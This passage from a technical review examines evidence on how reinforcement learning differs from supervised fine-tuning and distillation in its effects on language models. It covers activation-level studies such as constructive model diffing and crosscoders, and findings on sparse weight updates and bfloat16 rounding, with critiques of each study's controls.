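To support the broader claim that SFT reduces the effect of RL, researchers would have to try several kinds of SFT data, because general instructions and reasoning traces had such different consequences. They would also need repeated runs from each start. If evaluation noise is negligible, the sample-size formula for comparing two recipes also applies to comparing RL effects from two starts, with σ_RL as the standard deviation. Each start then needs twice as many runs as it would take to detect an RL effect of the same size from one fixed start. If σ_RL were 2 points, 2 runs would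 be enough to detect a 5-point RL effect, but detecting a 5-point difference between the RL effects from two starts, the size of the narrowing in NVIDIA's experiment, would take 4 runs from each start.

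## Internal features of RL-trained and distilled models

MiMo and the NVIDIA experiments measure the effect of RL by how well a model performs afterwards. Studying a model's activations could show more directly whether RL builds new reasoning processes or makes better use of those the base model already has. Such a study needs a model that was itself trained with RL, but it is easy to pick one that was only fine-tuned on text generated by an RL-trained model.

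### Which reasoning models had no RL stage

| Models | Post-training | RL on the model's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, all six | SFT on text mostly from an RL-trained DeepSeek model | none by DeepSeek |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B | distillation from larger Qwen3 models, with fixed text and then on-policy | none |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B | cold-start SFT, reasoning RL, more SFT, general RL | yes |
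| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT and RL | yes |
| R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo | RL from the base model | yes |

The first row has "none by DeepSeek" because Meta had already post-trained the 70B model's starting checkpoint. A Qwen3 model's name doesn't show whether it was trained with RL or distilled, since all eight models have a thinking mode. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba found that distillation took less compute than RL and was more effective for the smaller models.

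If R1-Distill-Llama-8B has an internal feature that its base model lacks, that feature is evidence about the effects of imitation, not about how RL changes the weights it trains.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* studied three distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B, and it labels them correctly. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with the other three still wouldn't isolate the effects of RL, because GPT-OSS-20B had an SFT stage that taught it to reason about safety rules.

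### Constructive model diffing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues test whether a base model can match a reasoning model with a little help at the right moments. They call the method constructive model diffing because they try to rebuild the difference between the two models from simple parts.

1. **Find the types of reasoning step.** The reasoning model answers about 12,000 questions, which yields some 430,000 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers average the activations at one layer. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each average x from a few entries in a dictionary of directions:

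   z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

   x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z contains the strength of each entry, and TopK sets all but the three largest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. The dictionaries have only 5 to 15 entries, so each entry has to cover a broad category, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result.

2. **Train a steering vector for each category.** A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. The base model reads the reasoning model's text, and the researchers find the places where the two models predict different next tokens. They label each place with the category most active in the reasoning model. They then adjust that category's vector until the base becomes more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. A small extra network sets the strength of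 the steering.

3. **Run the two models together.** While both models predict the same token, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, the matching vector steers the base model, and the base model writes the token.

4. **Measure how much of the gap closes.**

   recovered share = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

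For example, Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5 on GSM8K, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained from it by zero-RL, scores 97.2. The hybrid scores 95.5, so it recovers about 94% of the gap.

The table averages the results over GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 MATH problems.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 95% | 6% |
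| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 81% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −2% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 20% | 24% |

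The four RL-trained models average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their detailed results average 8.5% for the four R1-Distill models, or 10.7% with QwQ-32B included.

They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms its base already has, whereas distillation also adds new ones. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally. A distilled model has to imitate a teacher that may use unfamiliar methods. On this account, recovery rises with size among the distilled models because larger bases already have more of the teacher's mechanisms.

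Control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs confirm that the categories and vectors matter. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the full method recovers about 77% of the gap for both pairs. Choosing the category at random cuts this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions makes the hybrid worse than the base model. The researchers didn't run these controls on any distilled pair. The categories are also fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder with five seeds, an average of 93% of its entries matched between runs.

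### What the nine pairs hold fixed

The three 32B reasoning models provide the best evidence in the study because they are the only ones that share a base, and they end with similar accuracy, between 95.8 and 98.3 on MATH-500. The difference between 68% and 20% therefore doesn't come from how much each model improved over its base. The 1.5B models started from different bases, one of which had extra mathematical pretraining.

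The nine pairs are also less varied than they look, because all four RL-trained models come from one project and all four distilled models learned from the same DeepSeek data. A different RL recipe or teacher could give other results, and the study can't show how much they would vary.

The base model's scores may also be too low. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B at 92.9 on GSM8K and 68.6 on MATH-500, compared with 69.5 and 61.1 here. A better prompt might therefore give the base model most of the 26 points that the Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrid gained on GSM8K. With the higher base scores, that hybrid recovers about 60% of the gap on GSM8K and half of it on MATH-500, and the R1-Distill-Qwen-32B hybrid would score below the base on both. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different set-ups, but it suggests that the contrast between RL and distillation is real and that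 the 76% figure is too high.

The 2,048-token limit on responses may have held back the distilled hybrids, since a base model steered towards long, R1-style reasoning could easily reach it before finishing an answer. Oddly, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B itself scored 97.5 on MATH-500 under this limit, above the 94.3 that DeepSeek published. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed well with human graders overall, but it may have accepted some unfinished answers. Counting the responses that reached the limit would help to settle both questions.

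QwQ-32B's low result is weak evidence about the effect of RL after SFT, because a hybrid built on the original base would still recover very little if SFT had changed the model's mechanisms and RL had then changed only when the model used them. The right starting point for measuring that RL stage is QwQ's SFT checkpoint.

MiMo's four public checkpoints would allow this test. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, a hybrid should recover much of the gap between MiMo's base and RL-Zero models and between its SFT and final models, but little of the gap between its base and SFT models. However, MiMo's base model was already trained on reasoning traces, so SFT might add fewer new mechanisms to it than to Qwen2.5.

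### Distance from the base model

A distilled model may also be harder to reconstruct just because training changed it more. For example, two training methods might only alter how strongly a model uses directions its base already has, with one altering 5 directions and the other 50, all by the same amount. Ten steering vectors could then reproduce all of the smaller change but only a fifth of the larger one, even though neither method added anything new.

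*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives some idea of how large the difference in distance can be. It tests whether a linear probe trained on a base model to detect harmful requests still works on models descended from it. For each of four bases, a preliminary run included both an RL-trained model from SimpleRL-Zoo and the R1-Distill model from the same base.

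The cosine between a trained model's activations and its base model's on the same prompt is 1 if they point in the same direction. The average cosine was at least 0.9998 for the SimpleRL-Zoo models and between 0.79 and 0.96 for the distilled models. The RL-trained models' activations had moved by 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. If distillation left the lengths unchanged, its cosines correspond to movements of roughly 28% to 65%, which is at least 15 times as far.

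Tsatsos left the RL-trained models out of the main study because they had barely changed, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. He draws no conclusion from them about RL in general. That caution is justified. The records of the preliminary run are incomplete and don't identify one of the four RL checkpoints. The run measured activations only on the prompts, which were short safety questions, so it may have missed larger changes that RL on mathematics made to the models' activations during reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero was also trained on about seven times as many questions as SimpleRL-Zoo, so it could differ more from its base model.

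Still, the result makes distance a serious alternative explanation for the low recovery of distilled models. The steering rates support this explanation, since the hybrid steers only where the two models disagree. At 32B, it steered 23% of tokens for R1-Distill and 12% for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

But this kind of distance can't fully explain how much of the gap the hybrid recovers. The hybrid steered 14% of tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, close to the rate for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, but recovered only 19% of the gap, compared with 68% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. Among the distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B disagreed with its base most often and had the highest recovery. The comparison between the 14B and 32B models is imperfect because they have different bases, and the rate counts disagreements without measuring their size.

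Distillation can also change a model's activations a great deal while preserving distinctions the base model represented. In Tsatsos's main experiment, distillation rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 31 to 35 degrees. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts. Yet the base model's probe worked about as well on the distilled models as on the base. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation replaces the base model's representations wholesale.

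Venhoff and colleagues also cite the steering vectors' training loss as independent evidence, since the vectors for Open-Reasoner-Zero reached a much lower loss than those for the distilled models. But the loss measures how well the steered base model predicts the reasoning model's next token, and a reasoning model that writes in a style unfamiliar to the base model is harder to predict, whether or not it reasons by new mechanisms. The hybrid also uses these vectors, so the loss and the recovered share aren't really independent.

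They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could reflect either changed mechanisms or a weakness in how they trained the vectors. They also note that their categories lean towards mathematical reasoning, which makes the method hard to test elsewhere, and that the reasoning model influences the strength of the steering as well as its timing.

### Matching models on distance

Researchers would need RL-trained and distilled checkpoints equally far from the same base model to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of that distance. Finished public models rarely meet this condition, so researchers would probably have to train their own.

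- They would choose the distance measure in advance, for example the KL divergence between the base's and the trained model's next-token predictions. All models should read the same fixed texts, and these shouldn't come from only one method's models, because each method may look closer to the base on the other's text.
- They would save checkpoints often. Distillation may pass RL's final distance within a few steps, so the useful distilled checkpoints could be very early ones.
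- They would compare curves instead of single pairs. Two checkpoints at the same distance will usually differ in accuracy, and the recovered share is unreliable when the gap is small. Plotting recovery against distance for each method, with at least two seeds, avoids having to match everything at once.

If the two curves coincided, distance would be enough to explain the difference in recovery. If the RL curve were higher at every distance, Venhoff and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

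Another group of models could be trained by SFT without a teacher, using rejection sampling to select from the base model's own answers. If hybrids recovered most of these models' gain, the low recovery for R1-Distill would come from the teacher's text rather than from SFT as a method. On-policy distillation would test the reverse case, since the teacher scores text that the student writes.

### Crosscoders for models trained on the same problems

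Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, held more variables constant by training their own models. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, one with SFT and one with GRPO, for one epoch on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

They compared the models with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Let a_B and a_T be the activations of the base and the trained model on the same token. The crosscoder turns both into one list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds each model's activations from that list:

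f = ReLU(W_B a_B + W_T a_T + b)

â_B = D_B f + c_B

â_T = D_T f + c_T

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty during training keeps most features inactive on any one token. Each feature has one output vector for the base, d_B, and one for the trained model, d_T. Their sizes show how much the feature contributes to each model. The normalized relative norm combines them:

NRN = ‖d_T‖ / (‖d_B‖ + ‖d_T‖)

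Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. A feature's NRN is 0.5 if it contributes equally to both models, near 1 if it belongs almost entirely to the trained model, and near 0 if it belongs almost entirely to the base model.

Most features had an NRN near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced some features close to 0 and a substantial number above 0.8, some of them close to 1. RL produced very few at either end. Shi and colleagues plot these distributions without giving counts, so we can't tell how many times more of these features SFT produced than RL. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together gave the same pattern, as did a repeat of the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

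Shi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to the training method, but the runs also differed in other ways. SFT used reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained with RL, while the GRPO runs used text the models generated themselves. The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, was 50 times higher for SFT. These may be normal settings for each method, but they could have moved the SFT models further from the base model, and Shi and colleagues don't compare models at equal distances from it.

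The crosscoder may also have been more likely to find features from SFT than features from RL. Half of its training text was reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resemble the traces in the SFT data more than they resemble the RL-trained models' own answers. A feature that appears only in the RL-trained models' style of reasoning could easily be missing from that text.

The penalty can exaggerate differences too. It applies to the size of both output vectors, so if a feature matters only slightly to one model, shrinking that model's vector to zero may lower the total loss. The base model may therefore still have a feature whose NRN is near 1.

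Shi and colleagues also report that the features most specific to SFT settle early, whereas those most specific to RL keep changing throughout training. They ranked features by NRN at five checkpoints and compared the top 50. Many of the same features stayed on the list across the SFT checkpoints, but hardly any did across the RL checkpoints until near the end. This is weak evidence that RL keeps reorganising the model. If RL leaves few features with an NRN far from 0.5, the top 50 will include many near-ties, whose order small errors can change. They also trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint, and as they point out elsewhere, the same feature number can refer to different things in separately trained crosscoders.

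### Testing whether the features cause the gains

Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they selected the questions the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right. They kept the features clearly more active in the RL-trained model on all five tests, which left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

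Setting these features to zero made the RL-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56%. The tests in the last two rows of the table were not used to choose the features.

| Test | Correct by random guessing | Corrected in Qwen3-4B-Base | Corrected in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
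| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | about 25% | 21.2% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The selection of questions makes these results hard to interpret. The base model started with every selected question wrong, so changing its answers could only raise its score, while the RL-trained model's score could only fall. If the intervention had only made the base model guess, it would have corrected about the share in the second column. Both models beat guessing on CommonsenseQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge, but neither did on the two new tests.

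Shi and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen features. That control would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Scoring the questions the base model answered correctly would also show whether amplification makes as many answers wrong as it corrects.

It is also unclear how much generalisation there was to explain. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing among the test's five options, and its RL-trained version scored 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 77.6% to 76.1%. RL on mathematics could have taught the smaller model to respond to the questions in a usable way, though it probably didn't teach it common sense. Features that are active across several unrelated multiple-choice tests might well help the model give usable responses.

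The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that, with these recipes, SFT on a teacher's traces changed the middle layer of each model more than RL did on the same problems. Running SFT at RL's learning rate, or on the base model's own correct answers, would help show why.

### A single feature for tool use

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call external tools in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. Their crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each model. When they amplified one feature from the RL-trained model's part, the share of 40 test prompts in which that model named a suitable tool rose by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82). They selected this result as the best from many combinations of features and amplification strengths and didn't repeat it on new prompts.

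The features in this part of the dictionary respond mainly to the formatting around tool calls, so this feature may control whether the model starts a call more than how well it chooses a tool. Shportko and colleagues don't claim that RL gave the model an ability the base model lacked, and they didn't search for the prompt that elicits the most tool use from the base model. Before any intervention, the RL-trained model named a suitable tool in only 19% of prompts, so the feature may have strengthened a behaviour that the test rarely elicited.

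The study has no model trained by SFT on the same tool calls. Such a model would also have to learn the formatting, and it might acquire a very similar feature. The comparison isolates RL only if the tool-use training started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B. If it started from Alibaba's Instruct version, some of the differences in the crosscoder would come from Alibaba's post-training.

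## Sparse weight updates as a sign of RL

Findings about a model's activations depend on the tool and texts researchers use. Comparing weights is simpler, because anyone with two checkpoints can subtract one from the other and count the weights that changed. Several groups have found that RL usually leaves most stored weights unchanged, while SFT usually changes nearly all of them. If this pattern were reliable, researchers could use it to detect an RL stage that a developer hasn't documented.

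### The claim and its measure

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after a training stage. They define update sparsity as

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

They count a weight as unchanged if its two stored values differ by at most 10⁻⁵. The table gives seven of the ten pairs in their main comparison. PRIME is an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, and KTO is a preference method that trains on responses labelled good or bad.

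| Checkpoint before the stage | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (trained into R1-Zero) | GRPO | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | PPO | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7B-SFT | KTO | 96.0% |

Across the ten pairs, 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models Mukherjee and colleagues checked. They call all seven training methods RL, but six of the ten pairs used methods, such as DPO, that train on a fixed set of responses, and the highest figures come from these six. In the other four pairs, the model trained on its own fresh samples, and 68.5% to 86.0% of weights were unchanged.

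A sparse update can also be large in absolute terms. The 14% of weights that changed in R1-Zero amount to about 94 billion, and the same training raised its AIME score by 62 points. The share of unchanged weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread over nearly all weight matrices and had almost full rank, between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in the four models they tested. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. LoRA, by contrast, restricts the update to a few directions. Near-full rank is not very surprising, because even a very sparse update can have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which is 0.02% of its entries, gives a full-rank update. Rank also doesn't measure how large the change is in each direction.

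In another experiment, they ran full training, recorded which weights changed, and then trained only those weights from the same starting checkpoint with the same data and settings. The restricted run scored slightly higher than the full run, with 72.2 against 69.8 on MATH-500 for PRIME and an average of 41.9 against 40.3 over five tests for DPO. The two models' weights agreed to within 10⁻⁵ in 90.5% of positions for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO.

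Much of that agreement is automatic, since weights that neither run changed keep their starting values. If the full runs were about as sparse as the released PRIME and DPO models, 77% and 81% of the weights would agree for this reason alone, and between a third and two fifths of the changed weights would still differ. The experiment shows that training can succeed without changing the weights outside this set. Showing that the set is special would require a control run that trains a random set of the same size.

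### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01, the gap is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, so a weight has to move about half that, 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, before it rounds to a different stored value.

Suppose that training moves this weight by 10⁻⁶ at every step, always in the same direction. If the training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight, the steps add up and the 16-bit value changes after about 31 steps, or after three or four if each step is 10⁻⁵. If the software keeps only the 16-bit value, rounding erases each 10⁻⁶ step and the weight never changes.

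| Size of the weight | Movement needed to change the stored value | Same-direction steps of 10⁻⁶, with a 32-bit copy | Same-direction steps of 10⁻⁵, with a 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 31 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 245 | 25 |

The counts assume that the 32-bit value starts exactly at a bfloat16 value. Because of rounding, a low learning rate can leave most stored weights unchanged under any training method. Rounding may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no changes in the normalization layers. Weights there are often around 1, and a stored weight of 1 would change only after roughly 2,000 to 4,000 steps of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction.

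Steps also vary in direction. A thousand steps of 10⁻⁶ in one direction move a weight near 0.01 by 10⁻³, or about 16 bfloat16 values. If each step's direction is random, the typical net movement is only about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, barely enough to change the stored value once. So training can update a weight at every step of a long run and still leave its stored value unchanged at the end.

The fixed cut-off of 10⁻⁵ can also miss real changes in stored weights, because neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart for weights smaller than about 0.002. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 10⁻⁸, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for the KTO model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for the PPO model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeek-Math.

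*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tolerance proportional to the weight, which for bfloat16 amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. By this measure, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged in three models, and RL left 36.3% to 91.7% unchanged in twelve. RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, though the lower end of its range is well below Mukherjee and colleagues' figures.

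Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate in RL, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (2025), which found that sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits, with no improvement in task performance.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured update sparsity at single training steps. They ran GRPO on five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using four seeds. At each step, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 32-bit master weights (the copy that accumulates small steps), more than 99.4% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. The unchanged weights were therefore still within reach of training,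 although the word "subnetwork" might suggest otherwise.

These figures aren't comparable with those for a whole run. If a different 0.6% of weights changed at each of 400 steps, that would be enough to change every weight twice.

Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the result to how Adam, the usual optimizer, scales its steps. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradients are large or small. With default settings, a step can't exceed ten times the learning rate. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical single step is too small to change most weights above about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights in the models they measured are larger than that.

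They report that learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made their RL runs unstable and that SFT usually uses higher rates. So RL and sparse updates tend to occur together partly because RL needs low learning rates.

### Whether RL also avoids certain weights

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the pattern visible, but argue that it can't be the whole cause because common RL software accumulates updates in 32 bits. Their proposed explanation has three parts, each a "gate" that an update passes through.

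1. **KL anchor.** RL makes some of the model's own responses more probable and others less so, which changes its output distribution only slightly at each step. If a step Δ changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, its size is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the smallest curvature in the directions the step can take. Curvature here means how quickly the outputs change as the weights move. Clipping has a similar effect when the training recipe has no KL penalty.
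2. **Model geometry.** A pretrained weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others. Zhu and colleagues call the strongest ones principal directions and argue that small steps tend to avoid them, because moving along them would change the model's behaviour sharply.
3. **Precision.** Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so weights that RL moves only slightly appear not to have moved at all.

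The mathematics for the second part shows that a small update can't rotate the principal directions far. The sine of the rotation angle is at most ‖ΔW‖/γ, where ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the change in the weight matrix and γ is the gap in strength between the principal directions and the rest. This bound applies to any small update, including one from gentle SFT, so it doesn't by itself show that RL avoids these directions.

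The experiments support the account to different degrees. In one comparison, SFT and RL each started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar accuracy on mathematics. RL rotated the principal directions much less and left 68.3% of weights unchanged, compared with 18.8% for SFT. The shared base and similar accuracy make this a good comparison, but SFT may simply have moved the weights further in every direction. Distance from the base causes the same problem when comparing internal features.

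Zhu and colleagues also examined which individual weights changed. They approximated each matrix using only its strongest directions and called the positions with the largest values in that approximation principal weights. RL changed these less often than expected by chance, and changed small weights more often. Rounding could explain this, because principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight must move further before its stored value changes. Leaving out principal weights that were also small made the avoidance look stronger, but rounding would have that effect too, because the remaining weights are larger.

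To test whether the pretrained geometry causes the pattern, they altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. They rotated some of the internal coordinates in both layers and also reordered the attention heads in one. They then repeated RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere, which is good evidence that the pattern depends on the starting weights. Rounding could still explain the pattern, because rotating or reordering a layer also changes which positions hold small weights.

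Zhu and colleagues also restricted which weights RL could train in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When they trained only the half they classed as principal, the model moved away from its starting behaviour more slowly than with any other selection. When they trained only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, the results closely followed those of full training. Rounding could again contribute, because the model computes its answers with bfloat16 weights, and changes to large weights take longer to appear in that format. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights throughout would show how much of the difference comes from rounding.

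The LoRA experiments depend less on how individual weights are rounded. PiSSA, a LoRA variant, puts the principal directions into the small matrices it trains. In RL, it gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed early at higher learning rates. This fits the claim that RL works poorly along principal directions, though PiSSA may also need a different learning rate.

The evidence makes it plausible that RL updates avoid principal directions, but several of the tests can't distinguish this from the combined effect of small steps and large weights.

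### Longer runs and repeated runs

Sparsity falls as RL continues. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a gradual decline across successive checkpoints of PPO runs on both a 1B and a 4B model, while accuracy went up and down. Zhu and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern across separate runs. Two long RL runs from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of them documented at more than 3,000 steps, left 38.4% and 36.3% of weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for three other RL runs from the same checkpoint.

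The decline in sparsity may level off. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, sparsity settled at around 80%, and R1-Zero still had 86.0% sparsity after thousands of steps. But sparsity also depends on the training recipe, even when the method and starting checkpoint stay the same. DPO from Tülu 3 8B SFT left 81.4% of weights unchanged in the released model and 63.3% in Mukherjee and colleagues' own runs.

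Different runs from one checkpoint tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO with two seeds, about 60.5% of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, the Jaccard index for the changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

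RL runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. Wu, Li and colleagues compared two models trained with RL from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and two from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Within each pair, the cosine between the two models' weight changes was close to zero in nearly every layer. This is what one would expect if the size of the starting weights largely determined which stored values change, and the training run determined which way they move.

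Wu, Li and colleagues link the low cosines to the randomness of RL. Randomness may be part of the explanation, but the paired models also came from different projects and used different training set-ups. Estimating a noise floor for the weights would require runs that differ only in their seed. Rounding also adds noise when most weights move by only one or two bfloat16 values, so a near-zero cosine doesn't prove that two runs learned nothing in common.

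### Which part of RL produces sparsity

Unlike ordinary SFT, RL uses a reward, can make bad responses less probable, often has a KL penalty, and usually trains on text generated by the current version of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences matter.

The KL penalty makes little difference to sparsity. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Zhu and colleagues also got a sparse update (79.7%) from Qwen3-8B-Base using an RL method without the penalty.

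SFT on the model's own correct answers, called rejection sampling, is the most useful control for the other differences. The table groups Mukherjee and colleagues' results by the source of the training text and by whether training also used bad responses.

| Training text | Good responses only | Good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | rejection sampling, 91.2%; repeated rejection sampling, 69.4% | GRPO, PPO and PRIME, 68.5% to 86.0% |
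| Fixed text, after SFT on similar data | no result | DPO, 81.4% and 95.2% |
| Fixed text that differs from what the model would write | SFT, 6% to 15% | DPO, about 7% |

Rejection sampling produced sparse updates without negative examples, and DPO on unfamiliar text produced a dense update even though it uses them, so negative examples are neither necessary nor sufficient for sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main cause of sparsity is training on text close to what the model already writes.

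The table fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't match the learning rate or the number of steps across these cells, and either can change sparsity a lot. The dense DPO result comes from a released model, Zephyr-7B-beta, and they don't name the checkpoint they compared it with in the table. If they used a base model and the pipeline included SFT before DPO, SFT could account for most of the dense change.

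Their explanation for the effect of familiar text also needs some revision. They suggest that a model needs little change when it already gives the training text a high probability, but with Adam, making every gradient ten times smaller hardly changes the size of the steps. Familiar text could still lead to a small total change if the gradients point in less consistent directions, so that successive steps cancel. None of these studies measured how consistent the gradient directions were in SFT and RL.

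Weight updates can be sparse even when a model trains on responses from slightly older versions of itself. Miahi and Belilovsky trained on responses up to 31 steps old, and more than 98.5% of weights still kept their bfloat16 value at each step. But these responses come from nearly the same model, so using them is a much smaller change than switching to another model's text.

Rejection sampling also doesn't separate on-policy text from reward, because it selects answers by correctness. One control would be SFT on the model's own unfiltered samples. The expected gradient is zero at the start of training, because the samples come from the model's own distribution. Any movement would initially be random, and at a low learning rate the update would probably look very sparse even though the model had learned nothing useful. Another control would be RL with random rewards.

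On-policy distillation would be a further test because it trains on the student's own text but doesn't reward correct answers. If it left as many weights unchanged as RL at the same learning rate and number of steps, the reward wouldn't be needed to explain the sparsity. Adding an SFT run on the teacher's text, with the same optimizer settings, would show how much the source of the text matters.

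### Checkpoints of unknown history

Sparse weight updates alone can't show that a model went through RL. Rejection sampling, a form of SFT, left 91.2% of weights unchanged in Mukherjee and colleagues' table, more than any of the on-policy RL methods. Ordinary SFT can also leave more weights unchanged than RL does. Wu, Li and colleagues list 60.4% unchanged for a model trained by SFT on mathematics and only 46.5% for one trained with RL.

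They used the fixed cut-off of 10⁻⁵, which can make a large difference. DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RL-trained model, has 77.4% unchanged weights in their table and 53.8% in Zhu and colleagues'. Anyone who uses a threshold to classify checkpoints therefore needs to measure every model the same way, preferably by comparing the stored bits.

The measure also requires the checkpoint from just before the stage being tested. In one pipeline that Zhu and colleagues examined, SFT left only 0.6% of Qwen3-8B-Base's weights unchanged, and RL then left 69.5% of the SFT model's weights unchanged. Someone comparing only the base and final models would see a dense change and could easily conclude that there had been no RL. The same would happen with any reasoning model that had a full SFT stage before RL, unless its developer released the intermediate checkpoint.

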